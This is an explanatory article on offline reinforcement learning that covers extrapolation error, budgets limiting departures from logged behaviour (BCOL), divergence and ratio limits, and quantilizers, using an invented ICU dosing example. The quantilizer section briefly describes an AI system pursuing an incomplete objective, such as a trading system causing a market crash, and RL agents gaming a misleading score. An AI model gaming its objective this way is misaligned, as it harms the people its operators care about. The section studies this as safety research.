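# Limiting how far an offline-trained policy departs from logged behaviour

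## What offline reinforcement learning is and why departing from the data is risky

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a policy that collects more reward over time, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in every situation. In the usual online form, the algorithm runs its current policy, records what happens, adjusts the policy and repeats. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on a fixed log of past decisions and their results, and nobody runs the new policy until training has ended. The motive, according to Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is that trial and error is expensive in robotics or teaching and dangerous in driving or medicine.

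A log contains results only for the actions that somebody took. Where the new policy would act differently, its estimated value is a guess about what would have happened, and offline training includes no trials that could correct the guess before deployment. Several methods therefore limit how far, or how often, the new policy may depart from the logged behaviour.

### A hospital log

In an invented example, a doctor in an intensive care unit chooses a low, medium or high dose of a blood-pressure drug every four hours. The patient's readings at each decision are the state s, and the dose is the action a. The reward r is 1 if the patient stays stable for the next four hours and 0 otherwise. The doctor then sees a new state s′ and chooses again. One patient's stay is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon H. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead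 multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

The doctors' habits make up the behaviour policy μ, where μ(a|s) is the probability that a patient in state s received dose a. Usually nobody knows μ exactly, and analysts estimate it by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the logged choices. The learned policy is π. The Q function links the two, since it gives a number to every dose in every state:

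Q^π(s, a) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … if we start in state s with dose a and follow π from then on.

Improving on the doctors' decisions would be easy if we could compute Q^μ correctly. Q^μ is the value of giving a particular dose now if the doctors carried on as before afterwards, so we would give the dose with the highest value.

The log contains only one dose per decision. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, describe medical data as censored because the record shows how a patient fared on a particular course of chemotherapy, but not how the same patient would have fared had treatment begun with radiation. In this literature, "counterfactual" refers to what a different action would have brought. Causal inference uses the word more strictly, often for what would have happened to a particular patient. A Q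 value is an average over patients who share a recorded state, and it is the right average only if the record includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked grey but did not record how they looked, the high dose will look worse than it is.

In *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023) call a decision counterfactual when it differs from the one μ would have made, but they note in a footnote that such a decision need not be a true extrapolation. For example, suppose the doctors gave the high dose to one in ten patients in some state, and the log has thousands of these high-dose cases. A policy that always gives the high dose in that state departs from μ, but the data cover its choice well.

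### Two ways of updating Q

Algorithms learn Q by repeated backups. A backup takes one logged transition and moves Q(s, a) towards a target made of the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. There are two common choices for "what comes next":

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the dose that the doctor gave next

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the highest value that any dose has in s′

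The upper rule is SARSA, named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′. It estimates Q^μ using only the values of state and dose pairs that appear in the log. The lower rule is Q-learning, which aims to estimate the value of the best possible policy. Its maximum runs over all three doses, including any that no doctor gave in that state. A neural network returns a value for those doses too, but the log contains no record to correct it. In the slides for their paper, Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor state that backing up from the behaviour action produces no extrapolation error, and that all of it comes from the counterfactual maximum. Both rules are still subject to ordinary sampling error.

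Taking the maximum makes the target too high on average, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the three doses are equally good in s′, each worth exactly 5 points, and each estimate is independently 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is 4.6 only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is 5.4. The average target is therefore 7/8 × 5.4 + 1/8 × 4.6 = 5.3, which is 0.3 too high. SARSA's target averages 5.0 because the doctor's choice did not depend on the errors in the estimates.

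Uneven coverage makes the problem worse. Suppose the low and medium doses are common in the log, so their estimates are exact at 5, while the high dose is almost absent. Its true value is 3, but its estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 0. The maximum then picks the high dose half the time, which raises the average target to 5.5 and lowers the true average value of the chosen dose to 4. The new policy's estimated value is higher than that of anything in the log, but it does worse on the ward.

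Online training corrects this mistake because the policy tries the overrated dose, the result is worse than estimated, and the estimate comes down. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) pointed out that offline training lacks this correction, and they named the problem extrapolation error. They traced it to three causes. The log may not contain the action; it may contain too few outcomes of an action to show how the next state varies; or it may contain enough data, but training gives most weight to situations that the new policy will seldom meet.

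Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, then a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In the most informative experiment, two agents learned at the same time from identical data. One gathered the data by acting, while the other only read the log and did worse in every trial. When the log came from a trained expert, the offline agent quickly began to take actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar result on Atari games, where existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced the data. The diagnosis originated in these papers, and the failures they report occurred in methods with little or no protection against extrapolation. Most offline algorithms since then include some protection.

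### How the error grows along the horizon

An inflated target does not stay where it arose. The value of s′ goes into the estimate for s, which goes into the estimate for the state before it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this down as a recursion. Let ζ_k(s, a) be the total error of the Q estimate after k rounds of backups, and δ_k(s, a) the new error that round k adds. Then

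ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

Each round of Q-value updates discounts the worst error at the next state and adds a new one. The new error is likely to be large for actions outside the data, because training never reduces it there. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues enlarged a dataset of expert logs for a simulated running robot and still got policies with negative returns and enormous positive Q values.

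Suppose each decision in the hospital example adds the 0.3 overestimate from the equal-doses case. Without discounting, the estimated value at the start of a 20-decision stay is 6 points too high, while a patient who is stable throughout earns only 20 points. With γ = 0.9, the excess is about 2.6 points, and it remains below 3 for a stay of any length.

Repeated policy improvement creates another feedback loop, which *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls iterative error exploitation. The policy shifts towards overestimated actions, and the next evaluation spreads the overestimates to other states. The errors persist because every round reuses the same data. In the paper's gridworld, one improvement step based on the behaviour policy's values often performed better than several rounds of evaluation and improvement.

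Researchers have only recently measured how fast the error grows in practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a "combination lock" of H states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which looks one step ahead, with a version that follows the log for 64 steps before using its own estimate. Both matched their training targets about equally well. However, the one-step version was much further from the true values, which are known exactly in this task, and its error rose with distance from the end of the episode. Larger networks and lower learning rates reduced the error little, if at all.

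*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a modified lock and added a theory of how errors accumulate. Without discounting, and along a fixed chain of states, the value error at each state equals the sum of all the one-step errors after it. If those errors are independent noise, the total grows like √H. If they share a sign, as overestimates caused by taking a maximum do, it grows like H. Discounting caps the growth at a horizon on the order of 1/(1 − γ). The measured error grew much faster than either law predicts. When H increased eightfold, from 512 to 4096, the error of one-step learning rose by three orders of magnitude, rather than by a factor of about 3 or 8. Both laws apply to one-step errors of a fixed size, so the one-step errors presumably grew as well. Small training errors can therefore still add up to a large value error.

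The data in both lock experiments covered every state and both actions, so the experiments show only the error that accumulates through backups. Learning from a hospital log would add error from actions that the log doesn't contain.

Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor make the stronger claim that extrapolation errors tend to accumulate exponentially with the horizon. The slides relate this to a factor of (1 + δ)^H, where δ is the divergence between the two policies at a single step. One interpretation is that if π can make an action 1 + δ times as likely as μ did at each step, a whole stay can become (1 + δ)^H times as likely over H decisions. With δ = 0.1 and 50 decisions, that factor is about 117. It describes how poorly the log represents the stays that π would produce. It is a different quantity from the error in Q, and the lock experiments do not test it.

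### What counts as an unsafe update

Replacing μ by π can go wrong in largely unrelated ways. The average return may fall, so that patients as a group spend less time stable than under the doctors. Fujimoto and colleagues observed such a drop in their robots, and "safe policy improvement" methods are meant to prevent it. These methods return a policy that, with a stated probability, falls short of μ's average return by no more than a stated margin.

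A guarantee on the average return does not protect against rare disasters. If one patient in 2,000 receives a fatal dose and loses all 20 points, the mean drops by only 0.01 points, and a slight gain for everyone else is enough to offset that.

The update may also violate a constraint. For example, the hospital may cap the total amount of the drug per stay because of kidney damage that shows up only months later. The reward does not include that total, so a policy can raise the return and still exceed the cap. Extrapolation error can lead to any of these outcomes, but the experiments above measured returns and value errors, so they provide direct evidence only about the loss of average performance.

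### The dilemma

A policy that never departs from μ makes no use of counterfactual guesses. It also cannot do better than the doctors. A policy that departs everywhere could in principle be much better, and its whole estimated value rests on guesses. Kumar and colleagues put the two sides into one bound. Let an algorithm choose only among a permitted set of policies. In the long run the gap between its policy and the best possible one is at most

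γ/(1 − γ)² × C × δ̄ + α/(1 − γ).

Here δ̄ is the largest one-step error across the permitted policies, averaged over the log. The factor C measures how far those policies can stray from the logged states. It is 1 if only the behaviour policy is allowed, and it can be infinite if the set includes policies that leave the data. The loss from excluding better policies is α. Widening the set raises C and lowers α. At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 9,900 for the estimation error and 100 for α, so a small estimation error raises the bound much more than an equally small loss from caution. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller.

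Using more logged steps before relying on Q's estimate shortens the chain of estimates but also builds the logged mistakes into the target, so it does not escape the trade-off. When Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the follow-up actions in their lock data with wrong ones, the lowest rate they tried, the 64-step method diverged, although it was excellent on clean data.

On standard benchmarks, letting a policy depart too far from the data can lower its score much more than holding it too close. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested TD3+BC, a method that maximises Q while penalising distance from the logged actions, so a larger weight on Q loosens the constraint. They varied this weight on nine simulated locomotion tasks from D4RL, a widely used set of offline datasets. At a weight of 0.1 the mean score was 62.6, a few points below its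 peak at 1.5. The score averaged 66.6 over the settings up to that peak, 41.9 for weights above 1.5 and up to 10, and 19.3 for weights above 10 and up to 40. In that last range, two thirds of the combinations of task and setting scored below 20. The boundaries between the ranges were based on the results, so the exact averages matter less than the direction.

A penalty of this kind applies the same trade-off between value and distance from the logged behaviour in every state. BCOL, the method of Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, instead limits how many times the policy can depart from that behaviour in an episode, on the premise that a few decisions affect the outcome much more than the rest.

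## What a limit on departures guarantees and what it does not

Counting departures, as BCOL does, is one way to keep a new policy close to the logged one. An algorithm can also limit the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, the ratio of those probabilities, or the change in each action's probability, weighted by how little the log reveals about that action. A policy that is well within one of these limits can still far exceed another.

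### What an algorithm can limit

BCOL's budget requires that, in every episode π could produce,

(number of steps t at which π(·|s_t, b_t) ≠ μ(·|s_t)) ≤ B.

The limit applies to each episode, not to the average across episodes. The policy takes the remaining budget b as an input and must follow μ once b reaches zero. Liu and colleagues point out that such a policy never exceeds its budget after deployment, whereas a penalty during training does not guarantee any limit on how far the finished policy will be from μ. A departure is counted whenever the policy's action probabilities differ from μ's, regardless of which dose is given. Raising the chance of a high dose from 10% to 11% uses one departure, and so does always giving the high dose.

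A divergence measures how far the trained policy π departs from the logged behaviour μ. The simplest is total variation, half the sum of |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)| over all actions, which is the share of probability that π moves to different actions. An algorithm can keep it below a threshold in every state or penalise its average over the logged states. The average is a much weaker limit, because a mean of 0.01 allows a complete change of behaviour in one logged state out of 100.

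Liu and colleagues mention a divergence budget as an alternative to their own, since it would give a soft count of departures. But it would need well-calibrated estimates of both policies' probabilities, and they consider it better suited to discrete actions.

A limit on the importance ratio requires π(a|s) ≤ c μ(a|s) for every action in every state, but the departures it allows in each state multiply over an episode.

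The last option takes account of the amount of data. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, require in every state that

Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is a bound on the error in the action's estimated value. It shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve the cost of the same change. Under a further condition, this limit gives a high-probability bound on the loss relative to μ. A plain distance limit, by contrast, is equally strict for an action with ten records and one with 10,000.

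Suppose the log contains 1,000 decisions in one state: 600 low doses, 300 medium and 100 high. The table compares four policies in that state. The last column gives values from the square-root rule, scaled so that the first row is 1.

| Learned policy in this state | Departures | Total variation | Largest ratio | Uncertainty-weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% low, 30% medium, 11% high | 1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1 |
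| Always low | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 31 |
| Always high | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 94 |
| 59.9% low, 30% medium, 10% high, 0.1% a dose that no doctor gave | 1 | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

All four policies use one departure. The bottom one changes the treatment of only one patient in 1,000, so it is the closest to μ in total variation, but it is also the only one that breaks every finite limit on the ratio.

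### The loss from a fixed number of departures

A count budget limits the loss in average return only if something also limits the loss from each departure. This follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard result that *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves for any pair of policies.

Let V^μ(s) be the expected return from state s if the doctors stay in charge. The advantage A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) is then the expected gain from giving dose a once and handing the patient back to the doctors. If J is the expected return of a whole episode, and we leave out the scaling that Kakade and Langford apply to values, the lemma is

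J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[A^μ(s₀, a₀) + γA^μ(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^μ(s₂, a₂) + …].

To prove this, we follow an episode under π and write each advantage as the reward plus γV^μ(next state) minus V^μ(current state), which is correct on average. When we add up the discounted terms, every V^μ except the first cancels against the one from the step before. This leaves the return of π minus V^μ(s₀), where V^μ(s₀) is the return the doctors would have achieved from the same start.

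Averaged over the doctors' own choices, the advantage is zero in every state, because V^μ is the average of Q^μ over those choices. Steps at which π follows μ therefore add nothing to the gap, and only departures count. BCOL's policy also depends on b, but the argument still works if we treat b as part of the state. If no departure costs more than ℓ points on average, then

J(μ) − J(π) ≤ Bℓ.

This bound follows from the lemma but is not a theorem in the BCOL paper. If each departure loses at most 2 points, ten lose at most 20. The loss ℓ includes the later effects of a departure, since a bad dose may leave the patient in a state where even the doctors get poor results. ℓ is also the true loss, not an estimate, and we can't determine it from the log for a dose that nobody gave.

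A patient can earn at most 20 points in the hospital's 20-decision stay, so a budget of ten such departures, which allows a loss of 20 points, guarantees nothing there. The bound is useful only when Bℓ is smaller than the return that could be lost.

Now suppose one dose, which no doctor ever gave, kills the patient at once. With B = 1, a policy can give it to every patient at the first decision and stay within its budget. Each patient then loses all 20 points, the worst possible outcome. An overestimated Q value for the unseen dose is enough to cause this.

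With total variation of at most 0.01 in every state, π could give the fatal dose with a probability of 1% at each decision, which would kill about 18% of patients over 20 decisions. Any finite limit on the ratio rules out the fatal dose. The limit of Nadjahi and colleagues also rules it out, because their error bound is infinite for an action with no records.

The lemma also limits the new policy's gain to B times the largest expected gain from one departure. If the doctors could do better by 0.1 points at each of 1,000 decisions, a policy with B = 10 could gain only 1 of the 100 points available. BCOL is a better fit where one decision matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose log contains two kinds of route. A single departure joins parts of the two into the shortest path, so B = 1 is enough.

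Kakade and Langford studied a policy that departs at random. At each step it follows a candidate policy with probability α and μ otherwise. This limits the average number of departures but sets no cap for a single episode. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the average is ten, yet roughly one episode in 300 contains 20 or more. They proved that

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here Ā is the candidate's average advantage over the states that μ visits, and ε is the largest expected gain or loss from following the candidate once, in any state. The term with ε accounts for unfamiliar states reached through earlier departures. Suppose γ = 0.99, the candidate gains 0.5 points on average, and one departure can lose 2 points. The formula then guarantees an improvement only if the policy departs less than about once in 690 decisions. Real policies may do well with many more departures,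 but a good average over the logged states is weak evidence that a policy will do well if it often leaves those states.

Both results assume that the policy follows μ exactly whenever it does not depart, but in practice it often follows the cloned estimate μ̂. If imitation errors lose an average of 0.01 points per decision, then 990 decisions counted as following μ lose 9.9 points, almost as much as five departures that lose 2 points each. This loss does not occur if the doctors themselves make the remaining decisions.

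### How much likelier an event can become

A count budget can also limit the probability of rare disasters if a second limit applies to each departure. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, actions and transitions. Only the action probabilities differ between π and μ, so dividing the episode's probability under π by its probability under μ leaves the product of the importance ratios.

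Steps that follow μ contribute a ratio of 1. If each departure multiplies an action's probability by at most c, the whole product is at most c^B. Adding up all the episodes in which some event occurs gives

P_π(event) ≤ c^B × P_μ(event).

This bound also follows from standard definitions and is not a result from the BCOL paper. With c = 10 and B = 3, the factor is 1,000. An accident that happens to one patient in a million under the doctors' policy could happen to at most one in 1,000 under π. If the accident already happens to one patient in 1,000, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The same factor limits the weights on logged episodes in off-policy evaluation, which limits the variance of estimates from logs.

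If a policy can raise the probability of an action by a factor of up to 1 + δ at every step, it can raise the probability of an event over H steps by a factor of up to (1 + δ)^H. With a ratio of 1.05 at each of 1,000 steps, that bound is about 10^21. Keeping it to 1,000 would require a ratio of no more than about 1.007 per step. The bound is often far too pessimistic, because a policy reaches it only if all its changes make the same event likelier. Even so, a few large departures can be easier to bound than small changes at every step.

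BCOL sets no value for c. When its policy departs from μ, it moves towards the action with the highest estimated value, and if μ never takes that action, no finite c exists. This is normal with continuous actions. One of BCOL's two implementations uses a deterministic policy, which picks a single point from a continuous range. If μ spreads its probability over that range, it has zero chance of picking exactly that point.

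A hospital could restore the bound by allowing greedy departures only to doses that the doctors chose with probability at least 1/c in that state. With c = 10, the always-high policy in the table would just qualify. The restriction would exclude good treatments that the doctors rarely tried and depend on accurate estimates of small probabilities.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule, the "quantilizer", that limits the ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her paper on it. She was concerned about an AI system whose utility function leaves out something its operators care about, such as a trading system that makes money by causing a market crash.

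A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. Suppose doctors gave a high dose 10% of the time, a medium dose 30% and a low dose 60%, and the estimated values rank the high dose first and the low dose last. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 gives the high dose half the time and the medium dose half the time. The high dose becomes five times as likely, which is the maximum because a quantilizer can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q.

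It follows that the expected value of any harm that is never negative is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution. For q = 0.1 the factor is 10, and for q = 0.01 it is 100. The bound holds even if nobody has identified the harm, which could be kidney damage that the reward omits.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. To satisfy it for every possible harm, an agent must keep every action's ratio at or below 1/q, since any single action might cause all the harm. Within that limit, the agent gets the highest expected utility by raising the ratios of the best actions to 1/q first, as a quantilizer does.

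The guarantee also covers errors in Q if harm is defined as the amount by which Q overestimates an action, with underestimates counted as zero. If this overestimate averages 0.1 points over the doctors' choices, it averages at most 1 point for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Greedy maximisation has no such limit, since it may choose an action that the doctors never took and that Q overestimates enormously. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that a strategy which gives any probability to such an action can lose without limit.

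Underestimates have to be counted as zero because very large overestimates and underestimates can otherwise cancel out when averaged over the doctors' choices, and a quantilizer may then select mainly the overestimates. Carey proved that if only the net average error is known and individual errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. MIRI mentions the related weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution's expected harm is then already large, so multiplying it by 1/q gives a useless bound.

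Repeated decisions weaken the protection further, and MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle poorly. Suppose doctors make three independent decisions and give a high dose with a probability of 10% each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied separately to each decision, gives the high dose every time. If each high dose does one unit of damage, the expected damage rises from 0.3 units to 3, a factor of 10. But if damage occurs only after three high doses, its probability rises from one in 1,000 to certainty, a factor of 1,000, which equals the c^B bound.

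Applying the rule once to whole treatment plans avoids this compounding. With q = 0.1, no event during the stay can become more than ten times as likely as under logged behaviour, however many decisions the stay includes. But this limit would hurt performance if three high doses were the right treatment. Only one logged stay in 1,000 contains them, so the quantilizer could prescribe them in at most 1% of stays.

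Carey tested the whole-episode version on three simulated tasks by cloning only the human demonstrations with the highest scores. The scoring rule was deliberately misleading. In Hopper, for example, it rewarded the robot for leaning forward, while true performance depended on staying up and moving ahead. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the misleading score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance than the agents did. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than ordinary imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

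One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top of the base distribution, but the trained agents only approximated this from a limited number of demonstrations.

### Fewer departures and estimation error

None of these bounds shows how much a count budget reduces the error in Q itself. BCOL's optimality theorem identifies the best policy within the budget when updates are exact, which is not possible with a finite log. Liu and colleagues left for future work how making fewer counterfactual decisions improves the theoretical properties of offline learning.

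Suppose a departure would gain nothing at any of a patient's 20 decisions, but each estimated gain is independently 0.4 points too high or too low with equal probability. Without a budget, a policy that departs whenever the estimated gain is positive does so ten times on average, and the estimate of its return is 4 points too high on average. With a budget of one departure (B = 1), the estimate is only about 0.4 points too high, a tenth as much. However, at least one estimated gain is too high in all but about one stay in a million, so the policy still almost always departs, and every departure it makes is based on an overestimate.

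## Training a policy that may depart a fixed number of times

When a policy may depart from the doctors' behaviour only B times, training has to determine where to use those departures. An early departure may increase the reward only slightly and leave none for a later decision that matters more. BCOL treats this as a planning problem and solves it with backups like those of SARSA and Q-learning, except that every value also depends on how many departures remain.

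### The remaining budget as part of the state

Each episode starts with b₀ = B, and the budget then follows the rule

b_{t+1} = b_t − 1 if π(·|s_t, b_t) ≠ μ(·|s_t), and b_{t+1} = b_t otherwise.

Liu and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes expected discounted return while keeping b_t ≥ 0 at every step of every episode it could produce.

The policy's next decision depends only on the patient's readings, s, and the number of departures left for that patient, b. Two patients with identical readings may receive different doses because the policy has already used all its departures on one of them. With b added to the state, we can use ordinary dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each decision from the values of the decisions that may follow it.

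Q(s, b, a) is now the expected return from giving dose a in state s if at most b departures are allowed afterwards. If dose a is itself a departure, it has already been subtracted from b.

### The counterfactual-budgeting operator

BCOL's update, which Liu and colleagues call the counterfactual-budgeting Bellman operator, is

Q(s, b, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, b)],

where V(s′, b) is the value of reaching s′ with b departures left:

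V(s′, b) = max{ max over a′ of Q(s′, b − 1, a′), E_{a′∼μ}[Q(s′, b, a′)] } if b > 0,

V(s′, 0) = E_{a′∼μ}[Q(s′, 0, a′)].

At s′, the policy can either depart from μ, which allows any dose but leaves b − 1 departures, or follow μ, which gives the average result of the doctors' own choices and keeps all b. The operator takes the better option, except at b = 0, where the policy has to follow μ.

With B = 0, the update is expected SARSA, which gives Q^μ. With an infinite budget, b − 1 equals b, so departing doesn't reduce the budget. The operator then always takes the maximum, as ordinary Q-learning does, because the highest value of any dose is never below the average over the doctors' choices. In an episode of H decisions, any budget of H or more has the same effect because the policy can depart at every decision.

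For budgets in between, at most B steps along any chain of backups take the maximum over all doses. Liu and colleagues argue intuitively that this limits how much extrapolation can enter Q. But while b > 0, every step also takes the larger of two estimates to choose between departing and following μ. An overestimate can therefore still determine when the policy departs, but it can't make the policy depart more than B times.

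### Why the updates lead to the best policy within the budget

Suppose two tables of Q values differ by at most D in every entry. Their maxima over doses then differ by at most D, and so do their averages over the doctors' choices. Taking the larger of the maximum and the average cannot increase the difference. The operator multiplies the result by γ, so after one update the tables differ by at most γD.

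An operator with this property is a contraction, so exactly one table stays the same under the update, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

We still have to show that this table, the fixed point, contains the best values achievable within the budget. Let Q* be those best values, and consider a policy in state s with b departures left. If it follows μ, its expected value is the average of Q*(s, b, a) over the doctors' choices. If it uses any other distribution, its expected value is a weighted average of Q*(s, b − 1, a). A weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the best departure is to always give the dose with the largest value. If the doctors already always give that dose, following them is at least as good and doesn't use up a departure.

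The best value in state s is therefore the larger of the two results, as in the definition of V. So Q* satisfies the update equation, and since only one table does, Q* is the fixed point.

A small change in dose uses as much of the budget as a complete one, so when an optimal policy departs, it switches entirely to the best dose. BCOL's budget therefore favours a few extreme changes, which is risky where the value of the chosen dose is overestimated.

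### An example with three possible departures

Consider an episode without discounting. In each state μ always takes the same action, and the only alternative counts as a departure.

| State | If the agent follows μ | If the agent departs |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | earns 0, goes to s1 | earns 2, goes to s1 |
| s1 | earns 0, goes to s2 | earns 0, goes to s3 |
| s2 | earns 0, episode ends | earns 0, episode ends |
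| s3 | earns 0, episode ends | earns 10, episode ends |

The contraction argument holds only when γ < 1, but this episode always ends, so we can work backwards from its last decision. The next table gives the best return from each state for each remaining budget. The return from s2 is always 0.

| Departures left | From s3 | From s1 | From s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
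| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

From s1, one departure is worth nothing, because the agent would use it to reach s3 and have none left to collect the 10 points. With two departures, it can do both.

At s0 with a budget of 2, departing earns 2 points and leaves one departure for s1, where a single departure earns nothing, so the total is 2. Following μ earns nothing at s0 but leaves both departures for s1, where together they earn 10. The agent should therefore follow μ at s0. With a budget of 3, it can depart at s0 and still have two departures for s1, for a total of 2 + 10 = 12.

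The best returns for B = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2, 10 and 12. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 adds 8 points, four times as much as raising it from 0 to 1, so the return with a budget of 1 can be a poor predictor of the return with a larger budget.

We calculated these values from the true rewards, which BCOL would not have. The doctors in this example never depart, so a log of their decisions would contain neither s3 nor any of the rewards for departing. Suppose the network estimates that departing at s3 earns 10 points, when it actually earns nothing. An agent with B = 2 would give up the 2 points at s0, depart twice and finish with 0. An agent that plans uses its budget where the estimated gains are largest, whether or not the estimates are correct.

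### The training algorithm

The exact operator requires averages over the next state and the doctors' choices, and a maximum over every possible action. Liu and colleagues replace these with samples. From a logged record (s, a, r, s′, a′) they compute the target

r + γ max{ max over k of Q(s′, b − 1, a_k), Q(s′, b, a′) } if b > 0,

and r + γ Q(s′, 0, a′) if b = 0. Here a′ is the action that μ took next, and a₁, …, a_m are samples from the policy under training. Every record serves for all budgets from 0 to B, so the method needs no additional data.

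Training updates a Q network and a policy network together. The Q network learns to reduce the squared difference between its values and the targets, summed over all budgets. The policy network learns to give more probability to actions with higher Q values, also for every budget. Each network has a separate set of final outputs, called an output head, for each budget, so it can process all budgets at once. Liu and colleagues note that training on a random sample of budgets would save further computation.

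The targets come from a delayed copy of the Q network, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current network's at each update. This common practice keeps the targets from shifting too quickly. Liu and colleagues trained for one million steps.

BCOL has two versions, each built on an existing algorithm for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy that samples actions from a distribution. The SAC version of BCOL samples m = 5 actions for each target and omits SAC's usual bonus for random behaviour, which mainly helps online exploration. TD3, a successor of DDPG, trains a deterministic policy, so the TD3 version evaluates only one action for each target (m = 1).

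Both versions train two Q networks and give more weight to the lower estimate, 75% in the SAC version and 100% in the TD3 version. This counteracts overestimation separately from the budget. Earlier offline methods also did this, and Liu and colleagues kept it so that their comparisons would isolate the effect of the budget.

The formula for the sampled target introduces its own bias. Suppose doctors in state s′ give a low or a high dose with equal probability. With b departures left afterwards, the low dose is worth 4 points and the high dose 8, so following the doctors is worth 6. Always giving the high dose uses a departure and is worth 7, so the exact operator gives s′ a value of 7. The sampled target replaces the doctors' average of 6 with the value of the logged dose, so it uses the larger of 7 and 4 when that dose is low, and the larger of 7 and 8 when it is high. The resulting values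 average 7.5, which is half a point too high.

That average would be correct if the policy could see the doctor's proposed dose before deciding whether to use a departure to override it. It would accept a high dose without using a departure and override a low one. Under BCOL's run-time rule, that decision comes before the doctor proposes a dose, so the policy may earn less reward than the learned values predict. The two arrangements are equivalent only if μ always chooses the same dose in a given state. Liu and colleagues proved their theorem for the exact operator, so it does not rule out this bias.

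### The monotonicity penalty

An agent with more departures can always leave some unused. The best value of an action therefore never falls as the budget grows:

Q*(s, b + 1, a) ≥ Q*(s, b, a).

A neural network may break this rule during training. For example, it may value a dose at 7 points with one departure left but at 6 with two. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the Q network's loss for such inconsistencies:

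ω Σ_b E[(max{Q(s, b, a) − Q(s, b + 1, a), 0})²].

The sum runs from b = 0 to B − 1, with states from the log and actions from the policy for budget b. In the example the gap is 1 point, so that pair contributes ω to the penalty. If the values were 6 with one departure and 7 with two, the pair would contribute nothing.

The penalty leaves the fixed point unchanged. Q* never breaks the rule, so its penalty is zero, and its values match their exact targets, so neither part of the loss can fall further. Away from Q*, the penalty can affect training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may speed up convergence. With a finite log and an imperfect network, it can also change the final result. Liu and colleagues used ω = 10 for the locomotion tasks and no penalty for the mazes.

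The penalty does not make the policy cautious about unfamiliar actions, because it compares estimates for the same action at different budgets, never estimates for a rare action and a common one. If a dose's value is overestimated by the same amount at every budget, the penalty is zero. If only the estimate at the smaller budget is too high, training can reduce the penalty by lowering that estimate or by raising the one at the larger budget, but raising the latter would spread the error.

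### Choosing between π and the cloned policy

Training needs no estimate of μ because the log supplies the action a′. At run time no logged action is available, so BCOL uses the cloned policy μ̂ at the steps where the policy does not depart.

At each step, a rule called Select compares two averages:

- the value of departing, which is the average of Q(s, b − 1, a) over actions from π(·|s, b)
- the value of following, which is the average of Q(s, b, a) over actions from μ̂(·|s).

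If departing has the higher value and b > 0, the agent draws an action from π and lowers b by one. Otherwise, including when the values are tied, it draws from μ̂ and leaves b unchanged. The budget falls even if the action drawn from π is one the doctors would have chosen.

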